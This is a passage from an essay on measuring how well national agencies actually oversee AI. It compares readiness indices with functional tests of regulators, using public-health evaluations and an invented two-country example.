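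Bangladesh also has a UNESCO assessment, UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). Comparing the two would be an easy way to learn whether an official consultation turns up the same complaints as independent research.

### An index that each country adapts

Levy Yeyati's proposed Adaptive AI Readiness Index lets governments choose some of what it measures. A common part covers digital infrastructure, skills, the quality of institutions and economic stability in every country. Each government then adds one or more modules that match its priorities (innovation, economic growth, inclusion and rights, or development) and sets the weights after consulting business and civil society. Every country is also assessed on how well it learns and adapts.

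Each country would measure its distance from its own goals instead of being ranked against others, so Uruguay could improve without overtaking Estonia. Regional bodies would give technical help but wouldn't score anyone, and donors wouldn't tie money to the results. Levy Yeyati hopes to start with a year-long pilot in Latin America and later expand to between 30 and 50 countries.

He accepts that this would make countries harder to compare. Suppose two countries would each score 70 for innovation and 30 for rights. If one chooses the innovation module and the other chooses the rights module, they will report 70 and 30, although their abilities are identical. He therefore proposes a conventional index with fixed pillars alongside the adaptive one.

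The choice of modules is a more serious problem for AI governance, because a government that chose innovation and growth could leave out the sample indicators that come closest to measuring working capacity. These indicators, such as how often independent auditors examine high-risk systems, belong to the optional module on inclusion and rights. Moving them into the common part would fix this, since every country that uses AI needs some way to correct it.

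Levy Yeyati argues that removing ranks and money would also remove the temptation to chase higher scores. That would surely help, but Angola's percentage suggests that governments will still publicise a good result, and Levy Yeyati lists a better reputation among the reasons a country might join.

### What a test of function looks like

A functional test gives an agency a task and records whether the agency completes it. Alberto Chong and his colleagues ran such a test by posting ten letters to made-up addresses in each country. In 2011, Associated Press reporters sent the same questions about terrorism arrests and convictions to more than 100 countries with right-to-information laws. Only 14 countries answered in full within their legal deadlines. Guatemala sent its documents in ten days, and Canada asked for a 200-day extension.

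Four tasks would reveal a lot about an agency that oversees AI:

- Receive a complaint. Albayaydh and Flechais suggest sending people who pose as ordinary complainants, counting the steps they have to take and checking whether a free channel exists. They prefer this to a survey because people may feel confident about a channel they have never tried.
- Obtain documents from a foreign supplier. UNESCO's questionnaire shows whether regulators have the legal power to demand them. A test would show whether anything usable arrives.
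- Test a system in a local language. If assessors plant known mistakes in a chatbot's answers, they can count how many the agency's staff find.
- Order a remedy. The assessors would check that the person harmed received it. Uganda's ruling that Google had to register would count as a success only if Google then did so.

### Lessons from public health

Health ministries have used this mix of methods for years. In the Joint External Evaluation, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2016, a government first rates its own defences against outbreaks. Foreign experts then visit for about a week to question officials and inspect sites such as laboratories, and they agree with the government on a score from 1 to 5 for each indicator. The report lists recommended priorities, which the government can turn into a costed plan.

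An AI version could work the same way, with regulators from neighbouring countries as the visitors. They would see the paper files that index researchers miss. But the health version matched early COVID-19 results poorly, so it doesn't prove that expert visits measure performance.

WHO also encourages simulation exercises. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented emergency. In a drill, staff carry out one task, such as sending a sample to a laboratory. Larger exercises simulate a whole response as realistically as possible.

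The British government ran Exercise Cygnus in October 2016, in which about 950 people responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Three years later, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United Kingdom second in the world. The exercise was the better warning, but the government published the report only in October 2020, after the Covid-19 pandemic had begun.

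### Two invented authorities take the test

Ovanda and Norami, the two invented low-income countries, illustrate how a test might contradict an index. Norami's law on automated decisions and its three workshops earned it 97.7 out of 100 on the Global Index's indicator for redress and remedy. Ovanda's data protection law doesn't mention automated decisions. Suppose the Global Index's researchers gave Ovanda no points for frameworks and 2 points for having a working regulator, out of a possible 22 overall, for a score of 9.1.

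A visiting team now gives both countries' data protection authorities the same four tasks. The authorities know the tests will happen within six months, but not the exact dates.

| Task | Pass mark | Ovanda | Norami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive complaints | At least 8 of 10 test complaints get a free case number within a week and a reasoned reply within 30 days | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Obtain documents | A foreign supplier sends enough to explain one loan refusal within 60 days, or the authority takes its next legal step within two more weeks | No documents and no next step | No request sent |
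| Test in a local language | Staff find at least 15 of 20 mistakes planted among 200 chatbot answers and wrongly flag no more than 10 good answers | 16 found, 6 wrongly flagged | Nobody able to do it |
| Order a remedy | In at least 7 of 10 past cases picked at random, the person confirms that the remedy arrived | 8 of 10 | No past cases |

Ovanda passes three tasks and Norami passes none. Norami's law may still be the better foundation, because Ovanda's authority could lose in court if a bank argued that Ovanda's law doesn't cover automated decisions. The index score covers the rules people could rely on but not whether anyone would help them this year, which the tests measure.

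The results also show each government what to do next, which a rank can't. Norami needs someone to answer the phone, and Ovanda needs a way to get documents from abroad.

### Working on the task that failed

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who wrote about isomorphic mimicry, propose a method called problem-driven iterative adaptation. Officials begin with a problem they care about instead of a model institution from abroad. They break the problem into its causes, choose one they have the authority and ability to tackle, try something small, review the result within weeks or months, and adjust.

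Suppose Ovanda's officials ask why the supplier never replied and find that their letter went to a sales office with no legal duty to answer. They can't compel a foreign company, so they order the bank that uses its software to get the documents. If the bank's contract gives it no right to them, the officials could ask the central bank to require such a clause in all new contracts. Each attempt takes a few months, and the visiting team can repeat the test afterwards.

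A foreign consultant might have recommended a new AI law instead. That could take years, and the supplier might ignore it too.

Much of the evidence for the method comes from case studies, often written by its supporters. In Burundi, a low-income country, a World Bank programme with a similar approach reportedly cut the delivery time for school textbooks from most of a year to about two months. The experiment in which Ghanaian civil servants tackled problems in their own offices supports the general idea more firmly. Neither case involved a powerful foreign company, so regulators dealing with one might make slower progress.

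### Cost

Assessments made inside a country take a long time. Angola's took six months, while those in Laos and Chile each took about a year. India's took nearly 15 months, according to Outlook Business' *Tier II and III Cities Lag in AI Awareness*. Functional tests of one agency could be quicker because they cover much less.

The greater burden falls on the agency. Ovanda's nine investigators settle about 40 complaints a year, so ten test complaints would add a quarter to their work and delay real cases. Ten complaints would also be a weak test, because an authority that handled only 70% of complaints properly would still have a 38% chance of meeting a pass mark of 8. With 30 test complaints and a pass mark of 24, that chance would fall to about 16%, but the extra work would triple.

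Assessors could reduce the burden by sending a few test complaints and phoning people who complained in the past year. Phoning alone would miss everyone who gave up before getting a case number. The language test takes much less work. At two minutes each, one person can check 200 answers in about seven hours.

### Political sensitivity

A failed test embarrasses a minister far more than a low rank in an index, because the minister can blame the rank on the index's method. Governments may refuse to take part or, as with Cygnus, keep the findings private. UNESCO's process depends on high-level political support because its teams need ministries to give them access to files, and officials can withdraw that support.

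Assessors could agree before the tests that the results will be published after the agency has had three months to respond and try again. This would give officials credit for fixing problems. Some details should stay private, such as weaknesses that criminals could use to avoid the regulator. Levy Yeyati's rule against tying money to results also makes sense for tests, since agencies might otherwise prepare for the test and neglect everything else.

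### Assessors chosen by the assessed

UNESCO's rules call for an independent consultant, but governments are closely involved. India carried out its assessment with the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that promotes AI. In Malawi, NCST credits the report to the education ministry and the national commission for UNESCO.

Outside funding doesn't remove the difficulty. UNESCO worked on Chile's report with the government and a consultancy, as part of a project with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation that also covers Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. The foundation's president also wrote a foreword for the Global Index report, so one funder is connected to two of the main ways of assessing countries.

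The reports can still be critical. India's report found that smaller cities had not yet fully benefited from the government's computing schemes, and it recommended mandatory AI training for officials. Insiders also know which files to ask for. A reasonable compromise is to let the government help write the background report while outsiders pick the cases and run the tests. Random selection matters most, because an agency choosing its own ten cases would naturally pick its best.

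### Lost comparability

Donors deciding where to spend can't use UNESCO's country reports to rank countries, which is a real drawback. Functional tests allow more comparison between countries than one might expect. The Associated Press compared more than 100 countries by asking them all the same questions, and the answers were easier to interpret than most index scores.

Tests of AI oversight would need more adjustment, because a planted mistake may be easier to spot in one language than in another. Levy Yeyati's structure could help. Every authority would do the same four tasks, and each country would add others that suit it, such as checking a system that allocates fertiliser subsidies. Donors could compare only the common tasks.

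A pass would still apply to only one agency at one time. Ovanda's data protection authority could do well even if nobody at its health regulator had ever examined a chatbot, so assessors would have to name the agency in every result.

Neighbouring countries could keep costs down and results comparable by testing one another's agencies. Regulators in Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia, where many people speak Chichewa, could share one set of chatbot questions with planted mistakes, and each could send two people to run the tests in a neighbouring country.
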